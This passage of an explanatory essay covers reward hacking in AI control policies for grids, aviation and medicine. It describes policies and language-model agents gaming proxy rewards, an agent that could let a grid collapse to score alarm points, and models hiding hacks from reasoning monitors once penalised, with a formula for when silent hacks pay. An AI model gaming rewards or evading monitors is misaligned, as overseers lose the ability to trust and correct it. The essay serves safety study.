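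Suppose a grid policy can recommend either of two plans. The first solves the problem in three switching operations, but operators find it unfamiliar and accept it 70 per cent of the time. The second takes one operation and looks neat, so operators accept it 90 per cent of the time, but it overloads a neighbouring network that they cannot see. Rewarding the policy for acceptance favours the second plan. It could also favour late advice, since an operator with one minute left has little choice but to accept.

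In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models on rewards that stood in for human approval. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 per cent on programming problems. The robot hand that hovered in front of a ball and seemed to be holding it failed in the same way.

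The radiology experiment suggests that acceptance rates reveal little about accuracy. By a rough calculation from the published figures, radiologists adopted the first diagnosis on the ranked list in 71 to 85 per cent of all cases, and the diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning in about 80 per cent. A developer who logged only acceptance could not have told which format was better, even though accuracy was 9.7 percentage points lower with the list.

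Developers can reduce the danger by rewarding measured outcomes and treating operators' acceptance of recommendations as only one signal among several. They can also have experts review a sample of accepted recommendations without time pressure. Neither method is sufficient, because some outcomes appear late and experts also miss things.

### Warning the operator in time

A policy that warned operators whenever it was likely to fail would spare them from checking everything. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition based on this idea, with 100 participants. Each entry was an agent, a program that ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks while an "opponent" disconnected lines about once a day. The agent could also send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid.

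To discourage constant alarms, the organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget. It could hold at most 3 points, each alarm used 1, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points per day, so an agent needed 16 hours to earn back one alarm. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout. Any later, and an operator would have no time to study the problem; any earlier, and the alarm would be too vague. The ideal lead time was 35 minutes. An alarm t minutes before a blackout scored

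S = 100 × F × [1 − ((35 − t)/25)²],

where F is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its published scores fit only with it.) A week without a blackout scored 100, and a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. These points made up 30 per cent of the total score, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine warnings named the right area. The winner sent about 0.63 alarms per day, or roughly 80 alarms for eight blackouts. Some of the alarms that no blackout followed may have marked real dangers that passed, but an operator would still have responded to many alarms unnecessarily.

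Poor timing left the runner-up without a valid warning in one January week. It sent its last alarm 75 minutes before a blackout, 15 minutes too early to count, and had too little budget left for another. It then made a long series of switching actions before the grid collapsed. The winner kept the grid running through the same moment with four actions. When it failed later that week, it still had enough budget to send a warning.

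Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two other agents. A rule based on overloads and disconnected lines gave successful warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for one that searched for remedies by simulation. A rule that also simulated the loss of further lines raised the figures to 21 and 13. An agent that solves the easy problems fails only on the hard ones, where failure is harder to predict. This is a problem for human oversight, because the agents that most deserve trust may give the least useful warnings.

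The scoring also made reward hacking possible. Suppose an agent sent an alarm 35 minutes ago and the grid is close to failing. A blackout now would earn up to 100 alarm points, while a blackout two hours later without a new alarm would lose 200. The agent could therefore gain by letting the grid collapse now. Marot and colleagues looked for deliberate failures among the two best agents' blackouts and found none. This is mildly reassuring at most, because both agents sent alarms largely by hand-written rules and had not learned by trial and error to maximise this score. No human operators took part, so the competition tested only a model of their attention.

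### The price of a needless alert

Aviation has dealt with the same trade-off for decades. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor, ACAS X, uses mathematics similar to that of reinforcement learning but does not learn by trial and error. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its design. Engineers specify a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a penalty for each undesirable event, and a computer works out the best advice for every situation in the model. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe approved specifications for the airliner version in 2018.

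The calculation works backwards from the end of an encounter. The lowest expected cost from state s is

J(s) = min [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) J(s′)],

where the minimum runs over the possible advisories a, including none, c is the immediate cost, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A collision has by far the highest cost. Alerting the pilots has a small cost, and so does strengthening an advisory or reversing it from "climb" to "descend". Without these smaller costs, the best policy would issue an alert at the slightest risk.

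The penalty for an alert affects when the system issues it. In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 1. An alert now leaves a collision risk of 0.1 per cent, and an alert five seconds later leaves a risk of 2 per cent. But if the system waits, the aircraft may move apart on their own, making an alert unnecessary.

| Cost of an alert | Chance that an alert is still necessary after waiting | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
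|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.011 | 0.003 | wait |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.011 | 0.027 | alert now |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.201 | 0.198 | wait |

In the last row, the high penalty for an alert leads the system to accept a collision risk of 1.8 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent for a one-in-ten chance of not disturbing the pilots. No formula gives the right penalty, so the designers of ACAS X tuned it by simulating large numbers of encounters, counting collisions and needless alerts, adjusting the penalties and recomputing the policy. The penalties are therefore a proxy reward too, but engineers can change one number and see how both counts change, and they stress-test the resulting policy before anyone flies with it.

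The designers also had to allow for pilots who react late or not at all. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011), Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer included this uncertainty in their model so that the advice does not depend on a perfect response. Grid and hospital policies usually lack a similar model of the person they advise.

Needless alerts are a safety problem because people stop paying attention to alerts. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes Auto GCAS, a system without machine learning that has flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014 and takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Its designers put its main purpose last when they ranked its requirements: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". It acts only after the point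 at which a human pilot would have pulled up. One pilot in an earlier study thought that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include safety components used to manage the electricity supply. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the system, particularly when it makes recommendations. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's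 autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. A grid assistant that counts as a safety component would have to comply by the first date, and a dosing tool that counts as a medical device probably by the second. Much railway and aviation equipment is covered by separate safety laws, and Article 14 will affect it only through future rules under those laws.

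Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum number of bad recommendations that overseers must catch. A company might try to comply by providing a training course and an override button, but in one study, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice they received was wrong. The company would learn more by inserting known bad recommendations into operators' simulator sessions and counting how many they stop.

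### The cost of rejecting good advice

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors, often in a third or half of the cases. The bias may be weaker in everyday use. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, checked whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors who had received no assessment, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are evidence against wholesale copying, though they don't rule out that the chatbot misled some doctors.

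People can also do worse by ignoring software that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 physicians who worked with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with access and 74 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access missed most of the improvement it could have offered.

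In aviation, people have died because a crew rejected an automated system's advice. In July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but an air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the passenger crew to descend. The passenger crew followed the controller, and all 71 people on board the two planes died. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Hobbs and Li report that Auto GCAS, which acts without waiting for the pilot's agreement, has saved 13 pilots.

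This trade-off can be roughly estimated with the rates from the simulated ward. If physicians stop 83 per cent of 20 bad recommendations and 29 per cent of 980 good ones, they prevent about 17 errors but discard 284 pieces of good advice. Their oversight is worthwhile if a bad recommendation does more than about 17 times as much harm as losing a good one. A lethal dose of vasopressor surely does that much harm, but a fluid rate slightly worse than the best one may not. However, a physician who rejects a safe dose often chooses another that is just as good, so losing good advice may do little harm.

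## Detecting the failures before and during use

Operators catch only some of the bad advice they receive, so developers also check a policy for flaws before it reaches the control room and monitor it afterwards. Developers can rarely measure the true reward, and estimating it from old records can mislead them, as the off-policy evaluations of sepsis treatment showed. They therefore compare the policy with a trusted one, ask experts to grade it, search for conditions under which it fails, or try to prove that it obeys a rule.

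### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues found that the true reward can drop suddenly as policies become more capable, and they proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives one policy that people have checked and found acceptable, though not excellent, and another of unknown quality. It scores how abnormal the second policy is without access to the true reward.

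The detectors run the unknown policy in the simulator, for five episodes in traffic and 32 in the epidemic task. At regular intervals, they take the current state and compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action there. If P and Q are these two sets of probabilities, the Hellinger distance as the paper defines it is

H = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²,

where the sum runs over the actions a (for continuous actions, it becomes an integral). H is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. Suppose the trusted policy does nothing with probability 0.8 and switches a line with probability 0.2, while the new policy does the reverse. The distance is then 0.2. Pan and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far P and Q each lie from their average.

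A run produces many distances, which the detector reduces to one score by taking either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The researchers evaluated the scores by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows what share of problematic policies a detector catches, and what share of acceptable ones it wrongly flags, at each alarm threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 per cent, and random guessing gives 50 per cent.

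| Task and type of flaw | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, ontological | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, ontological | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

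Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, and one did worse than chance on the epidemic task. A policy's mean distance from the trusted policy can mislead. In an invented example, one epidemic policy matches the trusted policy on 190 of 200 days but makes a completely different choice, a distance of 1, on the ten days that matter. Another differs harmlessly by 0.2 every day. The harmful policy's mean is 0.05 and the harmless one's is 0.2, so a detector that uses the mean ranks the harmless policy as more suspect. The range of distances ranks them correctly, at 1 for the harmful policy and 0 for the harmless one. But it would miss a policy that always differs from the trusted one by the same large amount, because its range would also be 0.

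More basically, a large distance from the trusted policy does not imply harm. In the merging task with average speed as the proxy, the trusted policy was the network with only four hidden units. A policy that blocks the ramp behaves differently from this network, but so does one that merges more skilfully.

The evidence is also thin. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies give 21 pairs to compare, so 81.0 per cent means the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly, and each acceptable policy appears in seven pairs. One author labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which would be the hardest to judge in practice. The paper also reports the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, with *recall*, the share of problems caught. On the task with ten policies, all three detectors had a best F1 score of 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten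 policies.

One practical advantage of the method is that it could run during operation. Each time a grid assistant recommends a switching action, the company could compute what its older controller would have done and log the distance between the two actions. The comparison is not useful if the new policy steers the grid into states the older controller never encountered, because nobody has checked the older controller's choices there.

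### Newer detectors

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and tested them on five learning algorithms in 15 simulated environments, including Atari games and walking robots. One detector flags cases where the ratio of proxy to true reward departs from its normal value. Another flags cases where the correlation between the two rewards over 50 steps falls more than 0.5 below the expected level. A third, which needs only the agent's actions, learns which three-action sequences are usual and flags episodes with many surprising ones. The other three flag odd jumps in the reward, implausibly high scores and interference with the code that computes the reward.

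Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3 per cent of them. The combined detectors had a precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent. These figures imply false alarms in about 6 per cent of the episodes without hacking. With the same error rates, precision would be lower in operations where hacking is rarer. If hacking occurred in only 1 per cent of 10,000 episodes, the detectors would catch 82 of the 100 hacks but raise about 600 false alarms, so roughly seven in eight alarms would be wrong.

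The detectors that compare the proxy with the true reward were built for the two most common kinds of hacking, which made up 71 per cent of the cases. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined true objective, but an engineer who could calculate the true reward at every step could train on it instead of the proxy. They also report that the detectors flagged hacking about 12 episodes after it began. This delay is short in a simulator but would be nearly three months if each episode were a week of grid operation.

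The paper also gives two values for the combined detector's AUROC, 0.808 and 0.863, and in one passage describes all 2,156 labelled episodes as free of hacking. The results are therefore better evidence that such detectors can be built than that they reach a particular accuracy.

A method for language models, which Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, developed, tries to work out which reward a model has learned to pursue. It takes in answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning. If π₀(y|x) is the probability of answer y to question x before training and π(y|x) the probability afterwards, the implied reward is, up to scale,

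R(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a question. An answer that the model now gives four times as often has a log ratio of about 1.4, while one it gives half as often has a log ratio of −0.7. A second network learns to reproduce this reward, and the researchers then split its output into contributions from separate features of the text. They flag features that contribute unusually much in known examples of hacking. For a model that had learned to write long answers, the flagged features included restating the same point and adding unnecessary caveats.

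The score from these features separated hacked from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules and the proxy reward itself. Unlike a distance from a trusted policy, the method shows an engineer what has changed. In principle, it could reveal that a grid policy had begun to favour plans that use one particular line. But it works only after training, and it needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hacking it is meant to find, which a developer who has not yet noticed the exploit does not have.

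### Air traffic instructors as examiners

Experts can recognise bad work without a formula for the true reward. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) relied on such experts to test agents in Project Bluebird, the British air traffic project. They adapted NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers, which follows the British regulator's requirements. The agents could practise on about 30 simulator exercises, and the developers held back three more, each half an hour long, as a hidden examination. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report, and a certified assessor used the reports to give a final grade for each skill.

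Neither agent used reinforcement learning. Hawk followed rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon planned routes with an evolutionary algorithm. The developers revised Hawk after the first examination and entered it again.

| Agent and date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | satisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory |
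| Hawk, January 2025 | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | satisfactory | satisfactory | satisfactory | unsatisfactory |

A pass requires a satisfactory grade in every skill, so neither agent passed. Yet the assessor wrote that both agents kept the aircraft apart. The minimum separation on this course is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and a metric that counted only breaches of this minimum would have given both agents a perfect safety score.

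The instructors apply a stricter standard, under which a controller has to *ensure* separation, so that the aircraft stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. If an aircraft needs to climb through the level of another whose path it will cross, a safe controller first clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the other. An agent could instead clear it all the way up and plan to turn it in time. Nothing goes wrong in the simulator, but a blocked radio call or a slow pilot could bring the two aircraft too close together. The assessor noted that Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and gave one unsafe instruction.

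Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently graded 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between pairs of instructors (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, and Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. Both would be 1 if everyone ranked the runs in the same order. Agreement was clearly above chance and no worse for agents than for trainees, but it was moderate, so one instructor's grade for one run would be weak evidence.

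The results don't show how often reinforcement learning produces unsafe controllers. The examination method can still be used on reinforcement-learning controllers, since it needs only an agent that can give instructions in the simulator. The difference between counting breaches and judging technique matters there too. A policy that loses reward only when aircraft come too close gains nothing by leaving a margin for slow pilots unless the simulator includes such pilots.

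Expert grading is worst at detecting rare failures and harm that the experts cannot see. If a policy makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours on average, a 90-minute examination has about a 1.5 per cent chance of including one. An instructor watching a radar display would also miss damage that the display does not show.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Running a policy under ordinary simulated conditions finds rare failures slowly. If one episode in a million ends in an accident, a tester needs about three million episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. *Adaptive stress testing* deliberately searches for accidents. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to find near-collisions in simulated tests of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system.

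The method takes in the finished policy, a simulator, a definition of failure and a model of how likely various disturbances are, such as sensor errors or unexpected manoeuvres by another aircraft. A search program chooses the disturbances. It often learns by reinforcement learning itself, with a reward for causing a failure through likely events. For a run that ends in failure, the score includes

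log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …,

where each p is the probability of one disturbance. Suppose a grid policy causes a blackout after a single fault with a probability of 0.0001, and also after three independent events that each have a probability of 0.1. The scores are −9.2 and −6.9, so the search prefers the three ordinary events, which together are ten times as likely as the rare fault. The output is a complete example of a failure that engineers can replay and study.

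A failure found this way occurs in the simulator but may depend on a simulator bug, which the search program can exploit as readily as any other policy trained on a reward. If the search finds no failures, the policy may still be unsafe, because the search may have missed the conditions under which it fails. The score of one path to failure also does not give the policy's overall failure rate.

For reward hacking, the definition of failure matters most. However long it runs, a search for overloads on metered lines will not expose a policy that moves the current onto an unmetered line. Reward hacking may also happen in ordinary conditions, without a rare disturbance, as on the blocked ramp. A stress test helps there only if someone defines failure by something the proxy leaves out, such as a car waiting more than five minutes.

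### Proving properties of a network

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof instead of samples. A verifier takes the policy's neural network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves that the property holds for every input in the range or finds an input for which it fails.

A network with a single unit shows the principle. Let x describe how close another aircraft is, from 0 (far) to 1 (very close). The network gives the advice "climb" a score of max(0, 2x − 1) and the advice "no alert" a fixed score of 0.4, then issues the advice with the higher score. An engineer wants to know whether it always advises a climb when x is between 0.8 and 1. It does, because 2x − 1 is at least 0.6 in that range. This proves the result for infinitely many inputs, which testing them one at a time could not do. If the engineer extends the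 range down to 0.6, the method returns a counterexample, such as x = 0.6, where "climb" scores only 0.2.

In larger networks, each unit of this kind is either at zero or above it, and the proof has to cover the possible combinations, of which a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰. The software tries to rule out most of them without examining them one by one. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues applied their method, Reluplex, to 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Each network had 300 units, and together they replaced a much larger table of advice. The researchers proved, for example, that most of these networks never output "clear of conflict" when a nearby aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The method found counterexamples to some other properties, and a few checks ran out of time.

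Such a proof covers the advice at one moment. It does not show that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, which also depends on how the aircraft move and whether the pilots respond. Verifying the whole encounter requires a model of both, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. Wrong sensor readings can also place the aircraft outside the range that the proof covers. Each retrained network needs a new proof.

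A proof also covers only the properties that someone wrote down, so it can have the same omissions as the reward. An engineer could prove that the automated car on the ramp never hits another vehicle, but a policy that stops on the ramp forever satisfies this property. To rule out that policy, the engineer would also have to prove that the car eventually merges, which is harder because it concerns a whole journey rather than a single decision.

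### Monitoring language-model agents

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can have another model check it for signs of reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public data sets to test such monitors. Without special training, the models it compared reached an AUROC of 0.817 to 0.962. The four strongest did worse on the two data sets in which agents use tools over many steps, the setting closest to real work. The gains from further training on one type of task did not carry over to other types.

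A monitor can be weak despite a high AUROC. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 score records of agents that had exploited programming environments, along with 2,352 honest records. The study repeated the test with the agents' comments rewritten to remove any mention of hacking, and again with the comments deleted.

| What the monitor read | AUROC | Hacks caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
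| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning without mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUROC hardly changes, but the share of hacks caught falls by almost half. AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, including those that produce far too many false alarms to be usable. The last row is also the most relevant to a power grid, since a network that sets switches produces no written reasoning.

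Even a full record of an agent's actions may not be enough to show whether it hacked its reward. In an experiment in *BenchShield* (2026), a model classified 40 runs as hacked or honest using the task description, the agent's record and the reported result. It was right only 36.4 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. It missed 65 per cent of the hacks and flagged 62.5 per cent of the honest runs. The record shows what an agent tried, but an investigator may also need the grading program to know whether the attempt could affect the score. For a grid policy, this would mean keeping the reward calculation and the raw measurements along with the log of actions.

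*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in test environments so that a simple program, rather than a judge, can determine whether an agent used one. Grid engineers could do the same by adding an unmetered line to a simulator and recording whether the policy diverts current onto it. This would show definitively whether the policy uses that loophole, but a policy that ignores it may still use another.

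### When a detector becomes part of the reward

If developers penalise the failures that a detector finds in a model's written reasoning, the penalty may change the reasoning more than the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes evidence for this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing run in which training had acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

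If the number of hacks also grew by 26 per cent, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have reported an improvement while missing four times as many hacks. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The run was small and not part of any released model.

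The same can happen with any detector, because a penalty for being caught rewards a policy for avoiding detection as well as for behaving properly. Let g be the extra proxy reward from a hack, d the chance that the detector flags it, f the chance that it flags honest work, and P the penalty. Honest work is the better choice only if

P > g / (d − f).

If a hack gains 10 points and the detector flags hacks and honest work at the rates in *Terminal Wrench*, the penalty must exceed 13 points to deter hacks that the agent discusses openly and 26 to deter those it does not mention. At a penalty of 20, an open hack loses 6.4 points on average, honest work loses 1 and a silent hack gains 1.2, so training favours the silent hack. No penalty is large enough to deter an exploit that the detector flags no more often than honest work.

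Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that a policy trained against an anomaly detector would be optimised to get past it. The detector then becomes another proxy reward. Expert grades would have the same problem. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop reward functions and refine them with instructors' feedback, and a policy trained on such a reward could learn to look tidy to instructors without being safer.

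Keeping the detector out of the reward does not fully solve the problem if developers still use it to choose among policies. Suppose a detector catches 82 per cent of hacking policies, and a team keeps retraining until one passes. If every policy hacks and the detector's errors are independent, there is an 86 per cent chance that one passes within ten attempts. A company can reserve one test for the final decision and keep its details from the development team. If the policy fails that test and the team retrains it in response, a later pass on the same test is weaker evidence.

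## Correcting the reward and staying close to known behaviour

Developers can also prevent some reward hacking by correcting the proxy reward where it is wrong, or by keeping the proxy and penalising the policy for straying from a base policy, such as the operators' usual practice. Nearly all the evidence for either approach comes from simulators, mainly the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks that Pan and colleagues used in 2022.

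### Treating the reward as evidence

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, which treats the reward the designer wrote as evidence about the true reward. The inference follows Bayes' rule:

P(R | R̃) ∝ P(R̃ | R) × P(R).

P(R) is the prior probability that R is the true reward. P(R̃ | R) is the probability that a designer who wanted R would write the proxy R̃. This probability is high if a policy trained on R̃ in the designer's training environment earns high reward under R.

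Suppose every line in a simulated grid has a meter, and the designer rewards the policy for avoiding overloads on metered lines. This reward works equally well in the simulator whether the designer cares about all lines or only the metered ones. If both possibilities were equally plausible beforehand, each keeps a probability of 50 per cent. The real grid also has an unmetered line, and plan A moves an overload onto it. Plan A is worth 10 if only metered lines matter and −20 if all lines do, an average of −5. Plan B is worth 8 either way, so the policy chooses it.

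The method needs a set of candidate true rewards, and it cannot protect anything that every candidate omits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that it also assumes the proxy already produces nearly optimal behaviour where the designer tried it. The blocked on-ramp case violates this assumption because the policy hacked its reward in the training simulator.

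### Repairing a reward from comparisons

*Preference-Based Reward Repair*, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, can start from a proxy that fails badly. It adds a correction g(s, a, s′) to the proxy for each step from state s to state s′, and learns this correction from people's judgements:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is just the proxy.
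2. Run this policy and the base policy several times each in the simulator.
3. Pair every run of one policy with every run of the other, and ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Train a neural network on all the answers so far to produce the correction, and add it to the proxy.
5. Return to the first step with the corrected reward.

The method assumes that people usually, but not always, prefer the run with the higher true return. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two runs under the corrected reward, the predicted probability that a person prefers run 1 is

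P = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)).

The network learns the correction by minimising a loss with three terms:

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

L_pref, the usual loss for learning from preferences, sums −log P over all pairs of runs, where P is the predicted probability of the answer the person gave. L⁺ covers pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. It penalises the squared correction to both runs, which discourages changes where the proxy was right. L⁻ covers pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, and it penalises the squared correction to the preferred run only. Lowering the reward of the worse run therefore fixes a wrong ranking with the smallest penalty.

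Suppose, for example, that a new policy's run has a proxy return of 10 and the operators' usual remedy has a return of 8, but an operator prefers the usual remedy. The proxy assigns that preference a probability of 12 per cent, so L_pref is 2.13. Lowering the new run's return by 5 raises the probability to 95 per cent and cuts L_pref to 0.05. Raising the usual remedy's return by 5 would cut L_pref by the same amount but add 25λ₂ to the loss.

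The method prefers lowering rewards because most reward hacking arises when a proxy gives some bad behaviour too much reward. This preference also stops the policy from merely copying the base policy. In the tomato-watering world, the base policy watered only some of the tomatoes. With L_pref alone, training raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the new policy never tried watering the others. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the amount of data grows, so the method can still raise a reward that is too low.

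An invented example with four plans shows when the repair works well. C is the operators' usual plan.

| Plan | Proxy reward | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The policy first chooses A. The operator prefers C, so the method lowers A's reward below 5, and the policy then chooses B. In case 1, B is the best plan, and one comparison is enough to find it. In case 2, D is better than B. But the operator prefers B to C, as the proxy already predicts, so the method makes no further correction and never tries D.

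Once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is provably at least as good as the base policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences and comparisons that cover every run either policy could produce, which no control room could supply.

### How many comparisons it took

The researchers tested reward repair in four simulated tasks against five alternatives. The number of preferences per round depended on the task.

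| Task | Preferences per round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | 361 | 722 |
| Traffic | 361 | 722 |
| Insulin | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Epidemic | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, reward repair produced better policies than every alternative in all tasks except traffic, where learning a reward from preferences alone did equally well. The policies from reward repair eventually outperformed the base policy in all four tasks. These results are averages over only three training runs.

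Two of the alternatives failed in the tomato world. One ignored the proxy and learned a reward from scratch. After 1,800 preferences, it had learned that squares with tomatoes are good, so its policy stood on one such square instead of watering the rest. The other corrected the proxy but compared the new policy's runs only with each other. Those runs all went to the sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered, so the preferences gave no information about the tomatoes elsewhere. Comparing each run with the base policy avoided this problem.

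In these tests, a program rather than people generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. At one minute per comparison, a person would need about 208 hours for the first two rounds of the epidemic task. Human judges would also miss harm they cannot see, such as an overload on an unmetered line. The repair would then leave the flaw in the reward or even reinforce it.

### A guarantee for policies that stay close

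Laidlaw and colleagues leave the proxy reward unchanged and limit how far the policy departs from the base policy. Even a proxy that correlates with the true reward may be inaccurate in situations the base policy rarely encounters, so they penalise the policy for entering those situations more often.

They measure the departure by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures:

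χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1.

Here μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy, expressed as shares of time. Suppose human drivers spend 1 per cent of their time stopped on the ramp. If a new policy stops there 10 per cent of the time, χ² is 0.9²/0.99 + 0.1²/0.01 − 1, or about 0.8. At 50 per cent, it is about 24. If human drivers never stop there but the new policy does, χ² is infinite.

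Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Each gain is the new policy's return minus the base policy's, in standard deviations of the reward in question under the base policy.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a divergence of 1 gives (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, so the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. A divergence of 4 gives (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so a gain is no longer guaranteed and the true reward may have fallen.

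The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder. In standardised units, the remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. Changing how often the policy visits each state and action can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from the true reward.

To use the result in training, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

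J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²),

where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty: λ is 0.6σ̃ at a correlation of 0.8, but only 0.14σ̃ at 0.99. Since nobody can calculate the correlation without the true reward, a designer has to estimate it, and the guarantee is only as good as that estimate.

### Similar doses, different blood sugar

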